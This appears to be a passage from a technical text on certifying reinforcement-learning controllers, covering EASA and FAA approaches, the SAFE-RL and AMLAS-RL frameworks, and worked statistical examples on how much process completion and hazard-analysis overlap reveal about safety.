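EASA's approach to AI tools could also affect how teams test policies. A tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. Engineers can verify the crashes a learned stress-testing adversary finds by replaying them. But if the safety case relies on the adversary finding no crashes, or on failure rates from a learned simulator, nobody has independently verified the result, and by EASA's principle the tool should be qualified.

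### Learned and learning systems in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put more emphasis on individual applications, settling new questions with each applicant and drawing on that experience for its general policy. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned systems, which are trained before entering service and then stay fixed, from learning systems, which keep changing in operation.

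A frozen policy is a learned system, whether it was trained on labels or on rewards. It remains a learned system even if its developers retrain it every month and install each new version after testing, because no version changes in service. Assessors can therefore examine each version before it flies. A learning system changes in service, so assurance has to continue for as long as it operates. Bragg and Habli set out to solve this problem.

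The FAA puts a learned object detector and a frozen landing policy in the same category, but the landing policy still needs evidence from whole flights because it is a controller.

Makers of ground robots can't rely on general AI standards to fill these gaps. Dearstyne and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 international standard on managing AI risks, as an example of general guidance that does not specifically address reinforcement learning.

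### Diligence and safety

A common objection to all these frameworks is that completing their stages shows a team worked carefully but doesn't show that its controller is safe. For example, the delivery vehicle's developers followed their plans but checked only averages against the 20-timestep limit.

Completing a process is stronger evidence that a controller is safe when fewer teams with unsafe controllers complete it. Suppose a controller is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and 95% of teams with safe controllers complete every stage. If 80% of teams with unsafe controllers also do, completion raises the probability that the controller is safe only from 50% to 54%. If only 10% do, the probability rises to 90%. A stage therefore adds little evidence of safety unless an unsafe controller is likely to fail it.

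Dearstyne and colleagues argue that SAFE-RL is more than a "simple checklist" because developers must support every answer with evidence. EASA similarly advises authorities not to treat the themes of its framework as separate checklists. But the required evidence can still be weak. One published SAFE-RL answer relies on an assumption about what the drone will have on board, and another describes a display the team intends to build.

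AMLAS-RL offers a better answer because its stages are iterative and a policy can fail them. Imrie and colleagues returned to stage 3 after their vehicle did badly near the obstacle. That result was uncertain, but the verifiers had set a test for the policy and acted when it failed.

Process records also contain information that test results lack. A policy that passes on its first attempt and one that passes on its fifth can have identical final test reports, although the second is more likely to have passed by luck. A reviewer can tell them apart only from the record of failed attempts. Reviewers also need process records to find out whether the developers saw the test scenarios and whether anyone tuned the simulator on the flights meant to validate it.

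Teams can make a completed stage more informative by deciding beforehand which results would send them back. This is easy for a collision limit but harder for hazard analysis, because a list of hazards has no pass mark. Two teams can analyse the same system separately and use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both missed. If one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, they have found 23 between them. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be $20 \times 15 / 12 = 25$, which suggests about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards.
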